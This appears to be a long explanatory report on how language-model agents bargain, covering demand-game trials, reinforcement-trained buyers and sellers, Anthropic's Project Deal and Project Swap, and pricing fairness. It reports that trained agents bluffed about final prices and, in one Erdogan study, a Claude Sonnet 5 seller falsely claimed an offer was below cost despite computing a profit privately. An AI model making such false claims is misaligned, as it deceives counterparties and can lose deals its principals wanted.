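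In each round, both agents claim a percentage of the road and send a message. If the claims add up to 100% or less, each side gets its claim and any remainder goes unused. Neither agent has the option of accepting the other's proposal. This is Nash's demand game, with up to five rounds. Each extra round reduces the value of the result by 10%. If all five fail, a fallback rule divides the road in proportion to the traffic on each side.

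Aggressive agents were instructed to get as much of the road as possible, even at the other side's expense, while fair agents were instructed to find a division that was fair to both. In half the trials, the agents also received facts about traffic, such as the longer safety distance human drivers need. Each percentage in the table comes from 135 trials.

| Instructions | No deal, with traffic facts | No deal, without traffic facts |
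|---|---|---|
| Both agents aggressive | 68.1% | 70.4% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 45.2% | 29.6% |
| Only the self-driving cars' agent fair | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| Both agents fair | 0.7% | 0% |

The model and the rules were the same throughout, so the difference between about 70% and almost zero came from the instructions. A single fair agent prevented many of the failures, though the effect depended on which side had the fair agent.

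When only the human drivers' agent was fair, traffic facts made agreement harder. That agent used the longer safety distances to argue that its side's fair share was large. The people who divided lottery tickets in Roth's experiments had the same difficulty.

Aggressive agents agreed least often when the two sides had equal traffic. When given traffic facts, they agreed in only 1 of 15 such trials, compared with 35% of the others. Neither agent had instructions to look for an equal split, though it might seem the obvious answer in those trials.

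Fair agents sometimes conceded too much. With traffic facts, about 27% of their agreements left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed. That share was lost because the rules give unclaimed road to nobody. In a bicycle sale, if the seller would accept 60 dollars and the buyer offers 80, the seller keeps the extra 20.

The rules also kept the loss from failing to agree fairly small. The fallback division after five rounds is worth 66% of the same division in the first round, whereas the bicycle's buyer and seller would lose the whole surplus. Agents with more to lose might give way sooner, and a larger model might recognise that the fallback makes holding out pointless. The 70% figure therefore shows that aggressive instructions can prevent agreement, but it is a poor estimate of how often agents in a real market would fail.

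In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou and colleagues analysed how agents in these trials responded to each other. They had the same model label each message with categories such as acknowledging the other side's point, dismissing it, pressing for a concession or making a threat, and found that threats were rare.

After one agent pressed the other, the wording of the reply differed little between talks that later succeeded and talks that failed. Agents pressed back about equally often in both. Their claims differed much more. The agent under pressure lowered its claim 52% of the time and raised it 42% of the time in talks that later succeeded, compared with 24% and 67% in talks that failed.

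In all 330 failed negotiations, an agent raised its claim at least once right after the other had pressed or dismissed it, compared with 2.7% of the successful ones. Much of this difference arises because many successful negotiations ended in the first round, before either agent could raise its claim.

One failed trial shows that agents can keep changing their claims without getting closer to agreement. Two aggressive agents negotiated shares of the road, one for self-driving cars and one for human drivers, with seven self-driving cars for every two human drivers. Over five rounds, the self-driving cars' agent lowered its claim from 85% to 65%, while the human drivers' agent raised its claim from 30% to 50%, so the claims added up to 115% every time. In the last round, the human drivers' agent could have had 35% of the road by claiming that much. Instead, the fallback gave human drivers 22%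 and self-driving cars 78%, which was more than the 65% the self-driving cars' agent claimed in that round.

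## Whether training and information make agents firmer

Developers train most language models to be helpful assistants. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this training rewards politeness and agreement, so the models close deals on poor terms too readily.

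*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much the same group, gives the example of a buyer's agent running on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba. The agent had a budget of 56 dollars for a product listed at 70. It opened at 50, and when the seller asked for 60, it offered its entire budget. Across 128 products, Qwen3-30B captured 24% of the surplus in the deals it closed. GPT-5.4 closed 92% of the possible deals but captured only 44% of the surplus in them.

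These results fit the argument about agreeableness, but they don't show that assistant training is the cause, because Liu and colleagues compared finished assistants rather than the same model before and after such training. They blame "artificial empathy" for the poor results of general-purpose models. But when they had buyers face a seller that begged for a higher price, GPT-5.4 captured 42% of the surplus, barely less than it did from the ordinary seller.

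### A buyer trained on what it saves

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B further as a buyer, using reinforcement learning over many negotiations to make the moves that earned more reward more likely. Its reward was its share of the surplus, from 0 if it paid its whole budget to 1 if it paid only the seller's cost. It also earned 0 if it made no deal, and −1 if it made an offer above its budget, which ended the negotiation. Another copy of Qwen3-30B played the seller, and software kept it from selling below cost.

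The buyer's opening offers fell steeply over the first 12 rounds of training. For the next eight rounds they were so low that the seller kept refusing, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal reached its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and more negotiations ended in deals. From about round 30 it opened lower again and talked for longer, but still closed about 90% of possible deals. The deadlock passed because failed deals earned the buyer nothing, which taught it how far it could push this seller.

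After training, the buyer closed 92% of possible deals, up from 73%, and captured 84% of the surplus in them. It did less well against sellers it had not trained with. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as a buyer, but the trained buyer's average reward was higher, at 0.41 compared with 0.18. Against a seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.12, compared with 0.77 against the ordinary seller.

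### A seller trained on its profit

The multi-buyer study trained the seller instead of the buyer. One seller has a single item, a private cost and a public list price, and it bargains with three buyers in separate chats. It can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it has to choose how to divide them. The buyers' budgets are 40% to 55%, 65% to 80%, and 100% to 115% of the list price. The seller doesn't know which buyer has which budget, and all three open at 25% to 30% of the list price, so their first offers reveal little about their budgets. The buyers run on the trained model from the earlier study, which makes them tough opponents.

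If the seller makes a deal, its reward is

(deal price − cost) / (list price − cost),

up to a maximum of 1. No deal earns 0, and naming a price below cost earns −1. For a bicycle with a cost of 40 dollars and a list price of 100, a sale at 70 would earn 0.5.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B in this game for 72 steps. In the first 12, it learned to stop selling below cost. Until about step 30, it closed more and more deals, but at prices close to cost. After that, its prices rose as it also learned to find the buyer with the largest budget.

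They tested the result on unseen products, first with the same kind of buyers and then in a changed market. The new market had five buyers, who had more varied budgets and bargaining styles and chose their own opening offers. The seller had nine messages.

| Seller | Deals closed, familiar buyers | Share of possible profit per deal | Deals closed, new buyers | Share of possible profit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
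| Qwen3-30B before training | 35.5% | 5% | 73.7% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 82.8% | 70% | 70.7% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning | 68.0% | 18% | 95.1% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 with reasoning | 63.8% | 13% | 96.0% | 31% |

On the bicycle, the training would have raised the average price with familiar buyers from about $43 to $82. The trained seller also lost fewer deals than any other model in that test. Agreeableness can't fully explain why the general-purpose models did worse, because they closed fewer deals and also got lower prices. They often bargained with the wrong buyer. GPT-5.1 sold to the buyer with the largest budget in 38% of its deals, compared with 99.5% for the trained seller.

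Even so, the trained seller made no deal in 17% of these negotiations. All of these failures were deadlocks, because one buyer could always afford the list price. With new buyers, it failed 29% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Kimi closed at least 95% of deals in the same market, so almost all of those failures were avoidable. The trained seller still had the highest average reward, 0.54 compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1. At its profit per deal, it would have matched GPT-5.1's average reward by closing only 52% of deals.

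Liu and colleagues tracked the seller's profit and deals but not its opening prices or concessions, so it is harder to judge whether the seller learned to hold its price. They give transcripts for one product, a stroller bag with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99. Before training, the seller asked the first buyer for $22, then $20, and accepted $19. It never spoke to a buyer who could have paid $40. After training, it told all three buyers that it could not go below $34.99. One of them raised his offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted immediately.

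The trained seller held its asking price but did not stick to what it had said, and the game had no way for it to make a binding commitment. The trained buyer bluffed in the same way. It had a budget of 56 dollars and got its price by saying it could go no higher than 30. These are single examples, but they suggest that training on one side's profit teaches agents to call an offer final and then take a better one if it comes.

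### A reward for getting the item as well as a good price

In both of these experiments, a deal at the agent's own limit earned the same as no deal at all, so the agent lost nothing by risking a thin one. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, scored buyers differently:

MERIT = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio.

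Consumer surplus is the buyer's share of the surplus. Negotiation power measures how far the price fell from the seller's first offer towards the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio measures how similar the purchase is to the item the buyer wanted. The weights in the combined score come from 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations and chose the better one. The combined score predicted their choices at 0.80, and profit alone at 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

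Suppose the bicycle's seller opens at 120 dollars. A buyer who pays 70 scores about 2.2. A buyer who pays his full limit of 100 gains no money but still scores about 1.3, mostly because he has the bicycle he wanted. If he leaves without one, he has nothing to score. So an agent that pursues this score has a strong reason to avoid deadlock.

Oh and colleagues put the score into the agent's prompt as feedback instead of using reinforcement learning, which led agents to estimate the seller's cost and calculate what each price would be worth. With six recent models buying from DeepSeek-V3.2, the average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75 with one product and from 1.54 to 1.79 when the buyer could choose among several. The failure rate fell from 8.0% to 3.9% with several products but hardly changed with one (3.6% and 3.4%). The failure rates are better evidence than the scores, because the agents' feedback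 came from the same formula used to grade them.

They also trained a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to imitate negotiations that people had preferred. Its failure rate with several products dropped from 35% to 7%.

A rigid program did much worse. It raised the buyer's offers in equal steps from half of the budget to all of it, whatever the seller did, and failed in 64% of single-product negotiations. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the messages, however, the program closed 77% of deals, and its terms were good enough to beat the MERIT prompt on average score despite the deals it lost.

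Reinforcement learning doesn't always make agents firmer either. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to imitate a stronger model bargaining with itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. After reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the opponent, the models closed more deals again but lost some of the surplus they had gained. The researchers attribute this to their reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a bad one. The effect of training on firmness evidently depends on what the reward measures.

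### Knowing the other side's limit

The bicycle's seller had reason to ask for a moderate price when she had to guess the buyer's limit. If she knows the buyer's limit is 100 dollars, she can ask for 95, and a buyer who knows her floor is 40 can offer 45. If neither can revise, they lose the sale because each used the other's limit to seek a better price.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in the same markets with different amounts of information. The agents in each market were copies of one model, instructed to maximize their own gains. Under the "least" condition, agents knew only their own values or costs. The "coarse" condition added a general fact about the others, such as a ranking, and the "full" condition added exact figures.

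In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and completed each sale if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In a separate trading game, two agents swapped two goods, and each held plenty of the good the other preferred. The table gives total gains as a percentage of the maximum.

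| Game and model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Swapping goods, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swapping goods, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swapping goods, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swapping goods, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

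Giving agents exact values lowered the auction gains of nine models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more and nearly all models' buyers offered less, so many pairs failed to trade. Gains also fell when different models played the two sides, by between 5 and 15 percentage points in all six combinations that Erdogan and colleagues tried.

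In the swaps, exact values helped some models find better trades but led others to make more counteroffers that raised their own gain and reduced the total gain. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol made 1.50 such offers per negotiation, up from 0.63, where the second agent had more to gain from them. The second agent's gain, as a share of the maximum, rose by 11 percentage points, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. When there were ten goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and exact values raised the total gain for nine of the ten models.

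The bicycle sale is the closest test to haggling over one item, and the main problem there was lopsided splits. The coarse condition told both agents whether any price would suit both, and the full condition told them each other's limits. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100% when agents learned the limits. But the score for how evenly its deals split the gains fell from 0.89 to 0.17, where 1 is an equal split and 0 gives one side everything. A 96–4 split would score about 0.17, which for the bicycle means a price near $97 or $43.

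Haggling probably avoids the auction's losses because an agent can still accept an extreme demand. The auction, like Nash's demand game, gives nobody a chance to respond.

A negotiation with only two messages, an offer and a reply, is an ultimatum. When GPT-5.1's sellers made the offer, they took 69% of the surplus under the coarse condition and 97% when they knew the buyer's limit. A price of 98 dollars for the bicycle would be normal for such a seller. When the buyer made the offer, exact information cut the seller's share from 27% to 0.4%. These averages exclude failed deals.

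More time to talk made the split more even for several models. With six messages, seven of the ten did better overall under full information, counting both agreement and balance. GPT-5.1 was an exception, and it often used the extra time to give an ultimatum. In 17 of 30 negotiations under full information, it made an offer in the fifth message, which the other side could only accept or refuse, compared with 5 of 30 under coarse information. In 13 of those 17, it demanded more than in its previous offer.

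Erdogan and colleagues ran all these models at low reasoning effort, and each haggling result comes from 30 negotiations. Agents that reason more might foresee that the other side will also make an extreme demand.

### The case for a drift towards hard commitments

Experiments support part of the case for a drift toward firmer bargaining. Developers can train an agent to maximize one side's profit, and this training can make it open more aggressively. The agent then earns more than general-purpose models, even counting the deals it loses. These results all come from simulated sales against opponents that did not adapt.

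The market may favor such agents, but this is an inference, since none of these studies measured how vendors train commercial agents or how customers choose among them. A company comparing vendors can easily see the average discount each one obtains, but it is harder to see which failed negotiations could have succeeded. A vendor that trains for price may therefore look better than it is. Principals who write tougher mandates would also make agents firmer.

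Knowing the exact limits led to more extreme prices in the auctions and often to more lopsided deals in haggling. We can only infer that real agents will often have such knowledge, though weaker models have revealed their budgets when a seller asked.

None of these experiments tested whether firm talk leads to binding commitments. The trained agents bluffed, and bluffs stop working once buyers learn that a seller who says "I cannot go below 34.99" will often accept 32.50. The agents' principals would then have a reason to bind them to limits that the other side can verify. It is equally possible that everyone would learn to ignore final offers and keep haggling.

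A bluff can also lead an agent to refuse a profitable offer, even when nothing commits it to refusing. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a seller running on Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.40. It told the buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, though it had calculated a profit of 2.60 in its private reasoning. The buyer raised the offer to 26 and called it final. The seller repeated the false claim and refused, and both got nothing.

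### What could hold it back

Lost deals are the most obvious restraint on firmness. In the experiments, the firm seller remained profitable despite them, but its reward counted a failed sale as zero. A real failure can cause a loss, for example if a factory stops because a part hasn't arrived. Firm agents could then do worse than flexible ones. Similarly, warm agents in the MIT competition did better than cold ones by closing more deals.

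A firm agent also earns less as the other side becomes firmer. The trained buyer did poorly against the stubborn seller, which is direct evidence of this. Theory suggests that the market would settle at a mix of firm and flexible agents, but this is an inference. In the game where each side can commit to taking 48 of 60 dollars, committing stops being worthwhile once more than 60% of the agents on the other side commit. The drift toward firmness could therefore stop well before every agent commits and still leave many negotiations deadlocked.

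Repeat business should also favor moderation, because a supplier who loses badly in one negotiation may not return for the next. None of these training experiments let the same parties negotiate again, so they did not test this effect.

Some direct evidence supports training for cooperation. MERIT feedback improved buyers' scores without raising the average failure rate, and Bergemann and colleagues' reinforcement learning increased the number of deals. General-purpose models also start out cooperative, since the agents in Liang and Xu's main experiment almost always reached a deal without special training. Any claim about whether vendors would choose cooperative training is again an inference. A vendor of buyers' agents gains little from protecting the seller's profit unless its customers care about closing deals or keeping suppliers.

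Training the buyer and seller at the same time remains untested. Liu and colleagues trained their seller against frozen copies of an already trained buyer and left joint training to future work. They suggest it could lead to a stable balance, or to cycles in which each side keeps opening with more extreme prices.

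## Who gains and who loses when agents bargain

When an agent gets its principal a better price, the money usually comes from the other side. Most experiments with negotiating agents use imaginary goods, so a bad deal hurts nobody. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agents trade its employees' belongings.

### 186 deals in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 69 employee volunteers from the San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers shaped the agents' prompts. The agents then posted listings on Slack, made offers and closed deals without consulting anyone.

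Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the leading models. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants didn't learn which one until after a survey. Its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

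One item was a broken folding bicycle. When Opus represented both sides, the seller's agent suggested 75 dollars, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they agreed on 65. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer in another market, it got 38 dollars.

The usual gap was much smaller. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizable, since the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. Combined, they imply that an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would get about $5.13 more than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer, a quarter of the mean price. The estimates cover only completed deals, and they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

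If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel, and the price changes by only 23 cents. Each side therefore has a reason to get the stronger model, but neither gets a much better price once both have it.

A stronger model might still help everyone by finding more trades. Opus users in the mixed markets completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but some of those deals might otherwise have gone to Haiku users. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, fewer than the average of about 199 in the other three.

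### A disadvantage that people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each market, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realize they are worse off.

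A principal normally sees only the price that her agent got, so she can't tell what a better agent would have achieved. These participants could compare their results from all four markets. But they also ended up with different items in different markets, and a difference of a few dollars in price is easy to overlook when one bundle contains a snowboard and another doesn't. Twenty-eight people are also too few to rule out that most people would prefer the stronger agent's results.

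Asking for a tough agent made little difference. Claude read the interviews to identify participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were not significantly more or less likely to sell. The ones that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about a dollar and was not significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either.

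The agents could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked for the manner of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept it up while buying and selling. Nobody's livelihood depended on these deals, the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and both models came from one provider. One participant told Claude it was important to seem nice and "not a haggler" to coworkers. An order to bargain hard could matter more between strangers negotiating over a car.

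Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, which found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. If that holds widely, agents will reproduce some of the existing differences in how well people bargain.

The two findings may be compatible. In Project Deal, an interview produced the information for each prompt, so participants didn't need to know how to write a good one. They also all worked at an AI company, so their experience with language models probably varied less than the public's. In the MIT competition, where people wrote their own prompts for the same model, the prompts mattered a great deal.

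### What agents know about the people they represent

One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In September 2026, Anthropic published a more controlled follow-up, Project Swap, which measured how well agents understood what their principals wanted.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that 201 employees took part in a book trade carried out by AI agents. Each employee brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could compare each agent's ranking with the participant's own.

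The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books form 45 pairs, so an agent typically got 27 or 28 right, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But it found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. It told some agents to be ruthless and others to also make sure everybody got a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved results by about 0.12, six times as much.

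This is better evidence on the effect of instructions than Project Deal gave, because Anthropic chose the instructions itself. In Project Deal, the people who wanted aggressive agents also asked for higher prices, which made the two effects hard to separate. But the agents here swapped one book for another, with no price to negotiate, so ruthless agents had less to gain than they would in a sale.

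An agent that misunderstands its principal can also reach a deal that looks balanced to both agents but isn't balanced for the people they represent. If an agent thinks its principal loves a book she merely tolerates, it will overestimate how much she gains from a swap that gets her the book. Telling the agent to divide the gains fairly doesn't correct this mistake.

### Why an even split means unequal prices

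A bargain can be fair because both sides gain equally, which is the idea behind several axioms for dividing a surplus, or because the seller charges every buyer the same price. These two ideas conflict whenever buyers differ in the most they will pay.

Suppose a shop would accept as little as 40 dollars for each of its bicycles. The most that each buyer would pay varies evenly from 40 to 100 dollars, so the shop's most profitable single price is 70 dollars. Three of the buyers would pay at most 60, 80 and 100 dollars.

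| How the shop sets prices | Buyer with a limit of 60 | Buyer with a limit of 80 | Buyer with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ultimatum just below each buyer's limit | 59 | 79 | 99 |
| One posted price | No sale | 70 | 70 |
| Haggling that ends in an even split | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The personal ultimatums are unfair in both senses. The shop charges different prices for the same bicycle and takes 117 of the 120 dollars of surplus. But all three buyers get a bicycle, which doesn't happen under the posted price.

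If haggling ends in an even split, each buyer gains as much as the shop does. But the price is then halfway between 40 dollars and the buyer's limit, so someone who values the bicycle more pays more for it. The posted price is the same for every buyer, but it splits the surplus evenly only when the buyer's limit is 100. The buyer with a limit of 80 gains 10 dollars while the shop gains 30, and the buyer with a limit of 60 doesn't buy the bicycle.

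A posted price can still give both sides equal gains on average. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a platform that posts a price to a new buyer and seller in each round. It scores the price by how evenly the two sides gain, and a sale scores zero if one side takes all the gain. The strictest score counts only the smaller gain, while another uses Nash's idea of fairness. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100 dollars and a shop will accept as little as 40. At a price of 90, the buyer gains 10 and the shop gains 50, so the strictest score is 10. At 70, both gain 30, so the score rises to 30.

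How much buyers gain from a posted price depends on who chooses it. If a platform used the strictest score for all the shop's potential buyers, it would post a price of $60. Two-thirds of buyers would accept, and the shop and the buyer would each expect to gain about $13.30 per visit. The shop itself would choose $70, because it would then expect to gain $15 per visit, twice as much as the buyer.

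Charging everyone the same price can also leave many buyers worse off than personalized prices would. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, who estimated that personalized prices would raise profit by 19% over the best uniform price and reduce consumers' total surplus by 23%. But more than 60% of consumers would get a lower price, so the rest would lose more than the majority would gain.

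Buyers may punish a seller when they learn that someone else paid less. Xie also cites a 2010 experiment by Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester on customers who had bought an item shortly before a firm discounted it. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the firm's most valuable customers cut back most. Agents that routinely compare prices would make such differences harder to hide.

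### Buyers who would rather not haggle

Some inexperienced buyers avoid sellers who haggle because they expect a professional to get the better of them, so they miss deals that could have benefited both sides. Levmore and Fagan built a legal argument on this in *The End of Bargaining in the Digital Age* (2017), and they note that some evidence suggests these buyers are disproportionately women.

Negotiable prices also waste effort. Each car buyer tries to find out what earlier buyers paid, although the dealer already knows. If the dealer charged everyone the same price, a buyer could rely on other people's comparison shopping, as drivers do at a gas station. Buyers would also have no reason to hide how much they wanted the car.

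Levmore and Fagan therefore want the law to make professional sellers choose between charging all customers the same price and disclosing what recent customers paid. They apply this to car dealers, hospitals, and law schools that negotiate scholarships. They would make exceptions where different prices serve a useful purpose, such as making life-saving medicines available to people who can't afford the usual price.

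AI agents weaken part of this argument because they can search and haggle for people who dislike doing it. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, describes personal agents in the United States that look through bank statements for forgotten or duplicate subscriptions and negotiate with customer service. Insurers and telecom companies that used to profit from customers who never complained now face negotiators that don't get tired.

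Customers who don't use an agent could end up worse off. If a telecom company loses income to customers with agents, it has a reason to raise its standard price and give discounts only to those who ask. Sellers in Selcuk and Gokpinar's model raised their list prices for the same reason. Buyers in the model who disliked haggling could go to a shop with fixed prices, but people with only one or two local internet providers may not have that option.

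A rule that everyone must pay the same price would protect those customers and leave the agents nothing to negotiate. Requiring sellers to disclose past prices would be less drastic. If a buyer's agent knew that ten recent buyers had paid about 65 dollars for similar bicycles, it would have good grounds to refuse 90. But a seller who has to publish every discount has more reason not to give one, so disclosure could lead sellers back to fixed prices, which Levmore and Fagan would welcome.

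### Two identical fairness rules and no sale

Xie's model shows that agents can fail to make a deal even when their principals agree on what is fair and write the same rule into both mandates. In the model, a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's agent receive different information about how much an item is worth to the buyer. The principals choose their mandates beforehand and can't easily override them.

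The seller's mandate is to leave the buyer a share η of the item's value. The buyer's agent has to refuse any price that would leave him less than a share σ of it. (These are shares of the item's whole value to the buyer, without subtracting the seller's cost.) If the agents estimate the value at *m*ₛ and *m*ᵦ, they can trade only when

(1 − η)*m*ₛ ≤ (1 − σ)*m*ᵦ.

Suppose both mandates say that the buyer should keep 30% of the bicycle's value. The seller's agent estimates that value at $100 and asks for $70. The buyer's agent estimates it at $90 and can pay at most $63. Both agents have followed the rule, but they make no deal, even though the seller would have been happy with $63. When both mandates set the same share, the deal fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate.

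Two careful agents can still reach different estimates. Say the bicycle is worth either 60 or 100 dollars to the buyer, with equal probability, and each agent has a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. If the seller's agent has a clue pointing to 100, it estimates the value at 92 dollars and asks for 64.40. If the buyer's agent has a clue pointing to 60, it estimates 68 dollars and will pay at most 47.60. The clues conflict in this way 16% of the time, and the sale then fails even though the bicycle is worth at least 60 dollars to the buyer and only 40 to the seller.

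Proof that the seller's agent obeyed its mandate doesn't help here, because the agents disagree about the value, not the rule. Proof of the seller's clue helps somewhat. The buyer's agent would then have two equally reliable clues that point in opposite directions, so it would raise its estimate to 80 dollars and its limit to 56, still below the asking price of 64.40. If the seller's agent also saw the buyer's clue, both would arrive at 56. But the buyer's agent would need some way to prove its clue, since every buyer wants the seller to think the item is worth little to him.

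In Xie's model, a buyer who can identify the seller becomes less willing to buy from it later if it makes an offer above his limit, even if his agent refuses that offer. A seller that expects many more sales to the same buyer therefore has a reason to ask for less.

Xie predicts that principals who can't check how the other side's agent works will write rigid mandates that give sellers' agents little discretion and set high minimum shares for buyers' agents. If they can check, they can safely give their agents more freedom. But the seller may not pay for such checks, because some of the benefit goes to the buyer, who no longer has to investigate each offer. A seller may also pay for too much proof when evidence of a high value helps it charge more.

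### Who gets a good agent

Even if every seller used a fair rule, some people would have better agents than others. How fair that is to the people on both sides depends heavily on how they bargain.

Haggling gives the stronger agent the most room to use its advantage. Project Deal's price differences came from haggling, and so did the large differences between providers' models in Liang and Xu's experiment. With a posted price, a buyer with a weak agent pays the same as everyone else, as long as the agent can recognize a price that is too high, although a strong agent may still find a cheaper shop.

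The buyer's agent also needs little skill to respond to an ultimatum. But weaker agents have more readily revealed their buyers' budgets, which lets a seller demand a higher price. Better agents would therefore protect some buyers by keeping their budgets private before the seller names a price.

Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT study and is now at Harvard Business School, told the *Financial Times* that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. But she also thinks the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions as a way to allocate resources more fairly.

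Project Deal gives some support to both possibilities. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for a service like it, so some people evidently value having a representative for deals of about 20 dollars. But the price differences show how much a better model could be worth, and a company that sells several models can charge more for the better one.

Competition between providers may not fix this, because customers who can't tell that their agent did badly have no reason to switch. According to Colliander, the Project Swap researchers compared agents with human representatives, who often must meet legal standards. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. A license could keep the worst agents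 off the market, but it wouldn't make the rest equally good.

### What Anthropic has asked law firms

Like an AI agent negotiating for someone, a lawyer has to decide how far to push the other side on a client's behalf. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this question. According to Colliander's account of the report, two people with knowledge of the talks said the company wants to learn how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The agents Anthropic has in mind would haggle over goods, settle disputes with customer service and negotiate salaries. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*, describes the question as how to defend a client without crushing the other side.

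Anthropic has reportedly explored having users sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's mandate and the rules it must follow. It is also reportedly considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". These details come from a person close to the company, and Anthropic declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, so the ideas may never become policy.

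Project Swap suggests that a principal could lose very little by having an agent that looks out for the other side, since the ruthless agents gained only 0.02. The loss could be larger in a sale, where every dollar the buyer saves comes out of the seller's proceeds. The seller might accept that loss if the buyer's agent looked out for her in return, but in a single sale she would do better if only the buyer's agent did so.

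Lawyers can usually leave the other side's interests to that side's lawyer, and conflict-of-interest rules generally keep one firm from representing both sides of a deal. In Project Deal, Claude represented both sides of every sale, sometimes with a stronger model on one side. A provider that represents both sides decides how capable each agent is and how hard it may bargain. The bicycle's seller could learn from a signed mandate whether her agent will push for the highest possible price, but she would also need to know which models represent her and the buyer.

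## Ways to avoid deadlock and carried-out threats

If the bicycle's seller and buyer deadlock, at worst she sells to the dealer and he buys at the shop. A credible threat of harm makes deadlock worse for the threatened side by lowering its disagreement point. If the buyer's agent could do 30 dollars' worth of damage to the seller for refusing, she would be better off accepting any price above 10 dollars than selling to the dealer for 40 and suffering the damage. Going from refusing a deal to threatening or causing harm is called escalation.

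### Why threateners follow through

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business that threatens to spend 100 dollars on negative ads about a competitor unless the competitor leaves the local market. Suppose both are bicycle shops. Leaving would cost the threatened shop 300 dollars and earn its rival 300, while the ads would cost the threatened shop 500.

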